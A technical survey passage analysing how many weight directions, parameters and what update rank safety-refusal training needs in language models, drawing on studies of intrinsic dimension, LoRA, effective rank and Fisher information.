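The bound can depend heavily on the starting distance. Suppose a bowl has ten steep directions of curvature 100 and 990 shallow ones of curvature 0.0001, and the acceptable loss is 0.01. From a distance of 1, the bound is about 15, and the steep directions account for ten of that. From a distance of 10, the bound is about 340, because each shallow direction now adds 1/3 to it.

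Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the dataset, the model, the starting point and the tolerance. The same set of refusals could have a low intrinsic dimension for a chat model that has just lost its safety training and a much higher one for a base model that was never trained to refuse.

The method also depends on the subspace being random. Larsen and colleagues trained networks in full, found the main directions in which the weights had moved, and then trained again from the start using only those directions. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy, far fewer than random subspaces needed, because much of the information needed to solve the task had already gone into choosing the directions. Similarly, in the problem with 1,000 weights and ten constraints, someone who knew a solution could satisfy all ten constraints with one parameter, the position along a straight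 line from the starting point to that solution.

### Intrinsic dimension in fine-tuned language models

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. Both are old and have at most a few hundred million weights, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The tasks included MRPC, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (about 3,700 training examples), and QQP, deciding whether two questions have the same meaning (about 363,000). The threshold was again 90% of full performance.

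| Model | MRPC, random subspace | MRPC, with layer scaling | QQP, random subspace | QQP, with layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The best-known result, that about 200 parameters are enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, is the 207 in the last row. It comes from a variant that also learns one scaling factor per layer, which lets training concentrate the change in the most useful layers. With those factors, the reachable weights no longer form a random flat subspace, so the figure that corresponds to a count of constraints is 322, the result without them.

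QQP has almost 100 times as many examples as MRPC, but its intrinsic dimension for RoBERTa-Large was only 2.4 times as high, which suggests heavy redundancy. Part of the difference in intrinsic dimension comes from the 90% rule. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that a small dataset usually leads to worse full performance, which lowers the threshold.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally needed fewer trainable parameters on MRPC. This trend held across a wide range of models with layer scaling, but without it, BERT-Large needed more parameters than BERT-Base. They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that its intrinsic dimension on six tasks fell as pretraining went on. Both trends would follow from the work of Larsen and colleagues if better-pretrained models start closer to a solution. Neither trend implies that the data pin down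 fewer directions once the model has reached a solution.

The 90% bar would be far too lenient for safety. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a task with two possible answers, the bar is 76.5%, about three quarters of the way from chance to full performance. If full safety training makes a model refuse 98% of harmful requests, the bar is 88.2%, and the attack success rate at that level is almost 12% instead of 2%. A stricter bar can require many more dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network studied by Li and colleagues needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of a weaker network's accuracy and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own fully trained accuracy.

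### LoRA and the amount of information in the data

LoRA instead reduces the number of trainable parameters by limiting the rank of the update to each weight matrix. Even a rank-1 adapter (the set of added matrices that LoRA trains) has three million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving along one random direction takes only one trainable parameter, but it normally changes every weight matrix by a matrix of full rank. The rank of finished safety updates is therefore a separate question from how few trainable parameters are enough.

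Thinking Machines varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 in Llama and Qwen models. For supervised training, it used Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar learning curves, in which the loss fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then kept improving more slowly. This slowdown began earlier at lower ranks, and Thinking Machines attributes it to the adapter running out of capacity.

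One can estimate when that happens by comparing the amount of information in the data with the adapter's capacity. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter after long training, which gives the rank-1 adapter a capacity of roughly six million bits. The total loss during the first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. For language model data, this bound is usually about one bit per token.

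By that estimate, 256 refusals of 30 tokens each contain at most about 7,700 bits, and 10,000 of them contain at most about 300,000. Either set would fit into a rank-1 adapter many times over, but a large production dataset might not fit. For example, the supervised stage of Olmo 3 has almost 90,000 safety prompts, and memorising the responses could take nine million bits if they averaged 100 tokens. Learning a general habit of refusing should take far fewer bits, but nobody has a good way to measure how many.

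Reinforcement learning supplies even less information. In the policy gradient methods that Thinking Machines considered, each answer gets a single score. The model generates the answer itself, so only the score gives information about what the trainer wants, and a right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit. One of the mathematics experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had three million parameters, far more than the number of bits, which would explain why it did as well as full fine-tuning.

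However, bits and constraints are different units. Fixing one output to six decimal places is a single constraint but takes about 20 bits, while a request that the model already refuses nearly every time adds a constraint but almost no information. The estimate therefore shows that a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity, but not how many directions the data pin down.

The location of the trainable parameters also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared adapters on the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, with adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately. An adapter with 250 million parameters in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the MLP layers. If location matters at that scale, it should matter even more with only a handful of parameters.

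### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and keeps only the strongest pieces, two of them in the main experiments. The new matrix is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} t_i G_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $V$ contains the two strongest input patterns of $W$, $U$ the matching output patterns, and $\Sigma$ their singular values. The $G_i$ are fixed random $2 \times 2$ matrices, and the $t_i$ are the only trainable numbers. Training can therefore only recombine the two strongest patterns already in $W$. Many matrices share the same $t_i$, which reduces the total to 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes.

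Reinforcement learning on these 13 parameters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues also made a comparison using a baseline from an earlier study, where the model scored 88.2% before this training. Training 13 parameters raised that score to 91.8%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 91.7%.

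Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The untrained model averaged 40.3% over six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K. Training 13 parameters raised this to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Thirteen parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 achieved 87%.

At this size, supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. They argue that a supervised example doesn't mark which features of the answer matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

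The same distinction explains why a hundred refusals can count as either 100 constraints or 3,000. Rewarding any refusal leaves the wording open, so it gives the lower count. Part of the gap in the mathematics experiments may instead arise because the model didn't write the supervised answers itself. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

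The result shows that a good solution exists within a small set of well-chosen directions, but the 13 is not an intrinsic dimension. The $G_i$ are random, but they act inside a subspace that Morris and colleagues chose from the structure of the pretrained weights. A chosen subspace can satisfy any number of constraints with very few parameters. For example, a straight line to a known solution needs only one. The training data could therefore still pin down thousands of directions around the solution.

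The choice of starting model probably helped as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mostly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. All the experiments were on mathematics, so we don't know how far the results carry over to refusals.

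### A measurement on safety data

No one seems to have published a random-subspace measurement for safety training. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned chat models with random projections and found that they stayed about as safe as the originals, though two of the models differed more noticeably in how often they refused harmless requests. But those projections compress a model's internal representations, to keep it from encoding safety in a simple linear form. They don't limit the directions in which the weights can change, so the result does not give an intrinsic dimension.

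The missing experiment would be fairly simple. An experimenter could take a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training, and train it on 256 refusals mixed with ordinary answers to harmless requests. The harmless requests are essential because a single parameter might be enough to make a model refuse everything. The experimenter would repeat the training in random subspaces of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to perhaps 100,000 dimensions, with several random draws at each size.

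Success would need two definitions. To estimate the number of pinned directions, we would check whether the loss on the safety data comes within a stated tolerance of the loss after full fine-tuning. To estimate how many parameters safe behaviour takes, we would measure the attack success rate and how often the model refuses harmless requests, both on new prompts. The two definitions could give very different parameter counts, because a model can refuse reliably without reproducing the wording of the training refusals.

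Repeating the measurement with 1, 16, 256 and 10,000 refusals would show how much each new example adds to the threshold. If the threshold leveled off at a few dozen, that would mean most refusals impose the same requirements, whereas growth in step with the data would mean each new refusal adds requirements of its own.

A control modeled on Li and colleagues' shuffled labels could attach the same refusals to randomly chosen requests, harmful or not, so that no general rule would predict when to refuse. If this version needed a far larger subspace, the low count for real safety data would be due to the rule its examples share. Repeating the test on a chat model that has lost its refusals would show whether a closer starting point lowers the threshold here too. That could help explain how Zhang and colleagues repaired such models with a single example.

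The main technical obstacle is storing the random matrix, which would take 32 terabytes at 32-bit precision for eight billion weights and 1,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues and Aghajanyan and colleagues avoided this with the Fastfood transform, which multiplies by a structured random matrix without storing it in full. Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 subspace trainings for each model and dataset. Doing the same with an eight-billion-weight model would take a lot of compute but would be feasible, since Guo and colleagues needed only about 65 steps for full fine-tuning on 256 safety examples.

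## What the rank of a safety update does and does not show

Published measurements on safety data mostly concern the rank of the finished update, and they seem to conflict. In one model, a rank-six change to each weight matrix was enough to restore its refusals. In another, the change that safety training made to each matrix had an effective rank of 40 to 100. Rank describes only the change that training made, so neither figure is the number of pinned directions, which depends on how the loss responds to other changes.

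### One update is one direction

An update specifies a change for every weight, so it is a single vector in weight space, with one direction whatever its rank. Its rank depends on how those changes are arranged in the weight matrices.

A small case shows how far apart rank and pinned directions can be. Let the update be a two-by-two matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

that starts at zero. If the data require only that $a + d = 2$, gradient descent on the squared error raises $a$ and $d$ equally and stops at $a = d = 1$, with $b = c = 0$. This update has rank 2, the highest possible, but the data pin down one direction out of four. If the data instead require every entry to equal 1, they pin down all four directions, and the only solution has rank 1.

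In a language model, a few requirements can easily produce a high-rank update. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, one for each token position in the batch. The gradient of one number, such as the log-odds of refusing, can therefore have rank 50 for an exchange of 50 tokens. A batch of 20 such exchanges can give rank 1,000, and a few dozen steps can produce a full-rank update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

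Low rank also leaves more freedom than the name suggests. The matrices of rank $r$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns form a set of dimension

$$r(m+n-r).$$

The set of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of rank 1 has 8,191 dimensions. LoRA uses 8,192 numbers for the same matrix, but doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged, so one of those numbers is redundant. The set is also curved. Two rank-1 matrices usually add up to a matrix of rank 2, and sums of enough of them give every possible update. Unlike the random-subspace method, a limit on rank therefore does not confine training to a small flat subspace.

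### Four ways to measure rank

The exact rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. The stable rank takes their sizes into account:

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values (which equals the sum of its squared entries) divided by the largest of those squared singular values. An update with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of 4 and a stable rank of 22/16, or about 1.4. If all four singular values were equal and nonzero, both ranks would be 4.

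The "effective rank" that Perin and colleagues use in *LoX* also depends on the model's behaviour, so it cannot be computed from singular values alone. They start from the base model, add only the $r$ strongest components of the update to each matrix, and measure the attack success rate. The effective rank is the smallest $r$ that brings this rate to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. Suppose a base model complies with 60% of harmful requests and the aligned model with none. If adding one component lowers the rate to 12% and adding two lowers it to 0%, the effective rank is 2.

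*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy instead. It adds components from strongest to weakest until the sum of $-p_i\log p_i$ reaches a set share of its total, where $p_i$ is component $i$'s share of the squared length. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest component supplies 28% of the entropy, the top two 66% and the top three 83%, so a threshold of 80% gives a rank of 3. *LSSF* applies this method to a layer's outputs on 128 harmful requests, and the resulting rank varies from layer to layer.

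### Six components in LLaMA-2-7B

Perin and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B by direct preference optimization on 65,600 examples, then tested it with the top 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 components of the update in each matrix. The update's effective rank was 6, compared with 3 when the same model was trained on 22,500 examples. For Mistral-7B, the effective rank was 3 at both dataset sizes.

These figures are approximate. Perin and colleagues did not test five components, and they note that the result can vary because another language model judged the responses. A single extra harmful answer was also enough for a rank to fail the test.

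The effective rank of 6 describes the update to each weight matrix separately. Across the 224 matrices in the attention and MLP layers of LLaMA-2-7B, rank-6 updates form a set of about 15 million dimensions. The low rank therefore does not mean that six numbers, or six directions in weight space, determine whether the model refuses.

### High rank from full fine-tuning, rank 1 from LoRA

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on harmful requests paired with refusals. The update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. They call this high, which it is compared with a rank-1 adapter, but the largest possible value for these matrices is in the thousands.

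Full fine-tuning made the model safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made it about as safe while keeping its reasoning close to the original level. The same pattern appeared in two other models, with seven and eight billion weights, and on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The 14-billion-weight model still lost a little accuracy on the programming tests.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the LoRA rank in the MLP layers of the largest model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning each rank reached over ten passes through the data. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME, a mathematics competition, and close to the best on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Adapting one of the three MLP matrices in 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well. At rank 1, this adapter has about 300,000 trainable parameters.

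The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of rank. LoRA trained for ten passes and full fine-tuning for five, and both used the same learning rate, which may affect them differently. The safety tests also left out jailbreaks, so they don't show whether a rank-1 update protects against those as well as a full update.

To explain the trade-off, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a linear model that has learned a base task and then trains on a new one. The two tasks use separate input directions, but the new task's inputs contain a little noise along the directions of the base task. Full fine-tuning, if it runs to convergence, removes the model's response to that noise and so erases the base task. LoRA uses part of its rank for the new task and any spare rank to erase the strongest components of the base task. With $\Delta$ units of spare rank, the damage is at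 most about

$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{base}})},$$

where $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix that solves the base task and $C$ is the loss from forgetting it completely. One unit of spare rank costs at most about 0.8% of $C$ if the stable rank of the base task is 118.5, but up to 83% if it is 1.2. (Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the stable rank an "intrinsic dimension", but it is not the quantity that random-subspace training measures.)

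They argue that reasoning is a high-rank ability and tolerates spare rank well, while following simple instructions is not a high-rank ability. Consistent with this, LoRA gave no good trade-off when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without long reasoning, to refuse. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from LoRA on instruction-following models with seven and eight billion weights. Model size or training settings may therefore explain the small model's poor trade-off better than the kind of ability does.

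Mou and colleagues trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, with no general data. The table gives their results for supervised training. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems.

| Model and training | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
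| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

The fall to 9.3% on MMLU probably happened because the model refused to answer, since random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%. Mou and colleagues read its responses and found that it frequently refused harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also mention that their fully fine-tuned models often refused programming questions. Some of the apparent damage from high-rank updates is therefore excessive refusal, which might disappear if the training data included harmless requests with ordinary answers. When Mou and colleagues added 12,000 general examples, full fine-tuning of the Llama model reached 63.4% on MMLU, but its attack success rate went back up to 15.3%.

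LoRA did not always match full fine-tuning at producing refusals. After preference training on the safety data alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 29.4% with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. So whether a low-rank update is enough depends on the training objective as well as the behaviour the developer wants.

### How an update can have high stable rank and low effective rank

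Suppose an update has one component of strength 3 and 900 components of strength 0.3. Its squared length is $9 + 900 \times 0.09 = 90$, so its exact rank is 901 and its stable rank is 10. If the strong component alone is enough to make the model refuse, the effective rank is 1. The other 900 components contain 90% of the squared length but contribute nothing that the refusal test can detect.

The LLaMA-2-7B update looks rather like this. Perin and colleagues report how much of its length the strongest components contain, averaged over the matrices. Squaring their figures gives approximate shares of the squared length:

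| Components kept in each matrix | Share of length | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 15% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |
| 500 | 81% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 93% |

Six components restored the refusals, although the top ten contain only about 15% of the squared length. The strongest component must therefore contain between about 1.5% and 15%, which puts the stable rank between about 7 and 67. That range overlaps with the 40 to 100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found, so the two studies may well have measured similar updates in different ways.

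Most of the update may therefore be unnecessary for refusing the test requests. Some of it probably comes from fitting the exact wording of the training responses, and some from the random selection of examples for each batch. Without a penalty like the one in the film-review experiments by Kim, Kim and Ryu, little in full fine-tuning removes either part.

The remaining components are unnecessary only for the behaviour tested, however. The effective rank of 6 was measured on direct harmful requests in English, so the other components could still matter for jailbreaks, other languages or answering harmless questions. Perin and colleagues also did not test those components without the top six. If they could produce refusals too, the top six would be sufficient but not necessary.

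Raising the LoRA rank does not necessarily spread the update out either. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised the rank from 1 to the full width of the matrices in two RoBERTa models. On three language tasks, the stable rank of the update rose much more slowly than the LoRA rank. Mou and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of non-negligible singular values equalled the LoRA rank for ranks from 4 to 20. Both findings can be true because all of an adapter's components can be in use while a few account for most of the update's strength.

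### Overlap with the original weights

Mou and colleagues explain the small side effects of LoRA by the position of the update relative to the original weights. A rank-1 component with strength $s$, output pattern $u$ and input pattern $v$ changes a layer's output on the input $x$ by

$$s\,u\,(v^\top x).$$

A rank-one component $uv^\top$ of the update adds $(v^\top x)u$ to the layer's output for input $x$, so the output doesn't change if $x$ is orthogonal to $v$. A single component could therefore work like a switch, where $v$ detects harmful requests and $u$ pushes the model towards refusing. In one comparison, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the internal representations of harmless prompts less and those of jailbreak prompts more.

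Mou and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing the eight strongest input patterns of the update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. They recorded the similarity of the closest pair, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. It was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

But random patterns would also be expected to give a low value. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the highest value among all the pairs in such a model would be roughly 0.06. LoRA also starts with a random matrix $A$, which supplies the input patterns of the first update, so much of the near-orthogonality may come from the method rather than the safety data. The data have some influence, because adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the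 safety adapter did.

The eight strongest patterns are a small fraction of the original matrix's 4,096 input patterns. If the matrix has full rank, all 4,096 together span the input space, so no nonzero update can be orthogonal to every one of them. An update that is orthogonal to the top eight can still interfere with the other 4,088.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the explanation more directly by reducing the overlap. A penalty on overlap during training made no significant difference. Removing the 64 strongest original patterns from a finished rank-4 update lowered safety until they scaled up the rest. The adjusted update did slightly better than ordinary LoRA on three of the four reasoning tests and slightly worse on the fourth. Low overlap may help a little, but these results do not suggest that it is the main reason LoRA preserves reasoning.

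### New dominant patterns

Patterns that are nearly orthogonal to the original ones can also cause harm. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed the whole fine-tuned matrix instead of the update alone. They looked for "intruder dimensions", singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that have low similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix.

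A strong low-rank update can easily create a component unlike any in the original matrix. If the strongest original component has strength 10 and LoRA adds one of strength 12 along random patterns, the added component becomes the strongest in the new matrix. In a high-dimensional space, it has little similarity to any single original component, even though together they span the space. For example, a vector with 4,096 equal entries has a similarity of only 1/64 to each coordinate axis.

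In LLaMA-2-7B models trained on mathematics or programming, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions among the ten strongest singular vectors for LoRA ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any. Higher learning rates created more intruder dimensions, so models with the same training data and accuracy could have very different numbers of them. Intruder dimensions therefore depend heavily on how training fits the data.

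Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix and measured forgetting, which is how much fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text. In a LLaMA-2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. With a rank-16 adapter, the same reduction removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%, so at low rank the intruder dimensions also contained much of what the model had learned. LoRA generally still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after a single task, but not at high learning rates or after several tasks in a row.

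None of these experiments involved refusals, but they show that near-orthogonality does not rule out interference. Ordinary text usually has at least a small component along any new input pattern, and a strong enough update turns that component into a noticeable change in output.

### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Reinforcement learning and preference training often leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, meaning they had moved by no more than 0.00001. The updates still had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank in the four models checked, two of which had gone through preference training.

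Sparsity and rank are independent properties. The 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix has full rank, though only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero. A matrix of the same size in which every entry is 1 has rank 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model would already write. The type of loss seems to matter less. Supervised training on outside data changed most weights, but supervised training on the model's own selected answers left about 91% of them unchanged in one case. Preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. A safety dataset of another model's refusals could therefore produce a dense update, and a dataset of the model's own refusals a sparse one, even if both taught the model to refuse the same requests.

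Number formats also affect the count. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format, which cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, so a low learning rate makes an update look sparser. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only amplifies a real tendency of reinforcement learning to change some weights much less than others.

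Rounding also makes a near-maximum exact rank less informative. It adds small errors with no simple pattern, so even a true rank-1 change could appear to have nearly full rank once it is stored in 16 bits. A test of behaviour gives a much lower figure. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest component of each matrix's update and rescaled it to the length of the whole update. The resulting model reasoned almost as well as the fully trained one, according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026). This is a weaker result than an effective rank of 1 in the sense of *LoX*, because *LoX* adds components at their original strength. If the top component contains a tenth of the update's squared length, rescaling makes it about three times as strong.

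Two updates can change the same weights and still be orthogonal, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same preference training with two random seeds, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

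Comparing directions in this way would be more informative about safety data than measuring rank. An experimenter could train one model twice on the same refusals, with different random seeds, and compute the cosine similarity between the two updates. If each update is the sum of a part shared by both runs and an unrelated part, and the unrelated parts are the same size in both runs, the similarity equals the shared part's fraction of the update's squared length. A similarity of 0.1 would mean that the shared part made up 10% of the squared length. The data would have fixed at most that much of the update, because the training method can also push both runs in the same direction.

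## Directions to which safe behaviour is sensitive

To count pinned directions, we need to know how the model would respond to weight changes that training did not make. The Fisher information matrix describes this response for every small change.

### Fisher information

For a request $x$ and a response $y$, let $g_y = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the gradient of the response's log-probability, a list with one entry per weight. The Fisher information matrix averages $g_y g_y^\top$ over the requests and over responses that the model itself generates:

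$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[g_y g_y^\top\right].$$

For a small change $d$ to the weights, $d^\top F d$ equals the average of $(g_y \cdot d)^2$. To first order, this is the average squared change in the log-probability of a response.

The same expression gives the change in the whole output distribution. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta+d}(y \mid x)$ over the original model's responses. Expanding the second logarithm in $d$ produces a first-order term, the average of $g_y \cdot d$. It is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses must still sum to 1 after the change. For the same reason, the second derivatives of the log-probability average out to exactly $-F$. That leaves

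$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d,$$

with an error that shrinks with the cube of the step size.

Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in that direction. A step of length $s$ in that direction causes a divergence of about $\lambda s^2/2$. For a step of 0.1, the divergence is about 0.5 if the eigenvalue is 100 and 0.00005 if it is 0.01.

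Springer and colleagues use this formula for the loss on safety data. The divergence equals the rise in that loss if the model already gives every response exactly the probability it has in the data, which is an idealisation. In an appendix, they show that their results need only the weaker condition that the loss near the trained weights rises at least as fast as the formula predicts. By the formula, a direction is pinned at step size $s$ and tolerance $\tau$ if $\lambda > 2\tau/s^2$.

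The formula holds only for small steps, so it can underestimate how much a large step changes refusals. Suppose a model has a single weight, the log-odds of refusing rather than complying. If it refuses with probability $p$, its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.019 when refusal is 50 times as likely as compliance, so a model that refuses reliably looks insensitive. But a step of 3.9 towards compliance would make the odds even. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.15 for that step, and the true value is 0.60.

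Eigenvalues also depend on how the model is parameterised. The earlier model that returns $w_1w_2$ gives the same output at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). But the squared singular value of its Jacobian, which acts as the eigenvalue when the loss is squared error, is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, therefore compare curvature only between models with the same parameterisation. For the same reason, a count of directions for LoRA matrices is not directly comparable with a count for full weight matrices.

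### A graded count of pinned directions

With a hard threshold, a direction just above it counts fully and one just below it counts for nothing. Effective dimension, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a fraction:

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}.$$

A direction adds almost 1 if its eigenvalue is far above $\alpha$, almost 0 if it is far below, and exactly one half if the two are equal. The table gives the amount added for five eigenvalues.

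| Eigenvalue | Contribution at α = 1 | Contribution at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Effective dimension | 2.50 | 4.40 |

Setting the constant $\alpha$ to $2\tau/s^2$, where $s$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the tolerance, puts the halfway point at the threshold for a pinned direction. For a step of length 1, the first column corresponds to a tolerance of 0.5 and the second to 0.005. Larsen and colleagues derived this same sum for random subspaces.

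In Bayesian statistics, $\alpha$ can also be read as the inverse of the prior variance. Suppose that before seeing any data, we are equally uncertain about the weights in every direction, with variance $v$. In a linear model, data with curvature $\lambda$ along a direction reduce the variance there from $v$ to $1/(\lambda + 1/v)$. This removes a share $\lambda/(\lambda + 1/v)$ of the original variance, so $\alpha = 1/v$. A small $\alpha$ means that we knew little beforehand, so even weak evidence can remove most of the uncertainty along a direction.

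In this reading $\lambda$ is the total curvature from all the examples, not the average per example. If 10,000 refusals had the same average spectrum as 100, every total eigenvalue would be 100 times as large, which is equivalent to dividing $\alpha$ by 100. In the table, that would raise the effective dimension from 2.50 to 4.40. More refusals of the same kind can therefore pin down more directions by strengthening weak requirements, without adding new kinds of requirement.

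The number of examples still limits how many directions the data can pin down. Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with $k$ weights and $n < k$ observations, the data leave the variance of the weights unchanged in $k-n$ directions. The effective dimension therefore can't exceed $n$, which is also the limit from the Jacobian when each example has one output.

But very small eigenvalues can add up. A million eigenvalues of $\alpha/1000$ add about 1,000 to the effective dimension, so a plot of the largest few dozen eigenvalues is not enough to determine it for a model with billions of weights.

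### The spectrum from 100 safe completions

Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe completions in BeaverTails, a dataset of requests with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The full Fisher matrix for a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately. They flattened its gradient on each completion into a list and multiplied this by a random matrix of +1s and −1s to reduce it to 4,096 numbers. From the 100 shortened gradients, they computed a 4,096 by 4,096 Fisher matrix and its eigenvalues.

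The eigenvalues fell off steeply, in much the same way in every layer and for both the attention and MLP matrices. Springer and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends on a small number of sharply curved directions, which is one of the conditions in their theory of why later fine-tuning damages safety.

Part of this decay is built into the method. With one gradient $g_i$ per completion, the estimate is

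$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} g_i g_i^\top.$$

Each term has rank 1, so the sum has rank at most 100. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues must therefore be zero, and this would be true for any 100 texts. The random projection does not cause this. It changes the cosine similarity between two gradients by only about 1/64, so it should neither create nor hide much structure among 100 of them.

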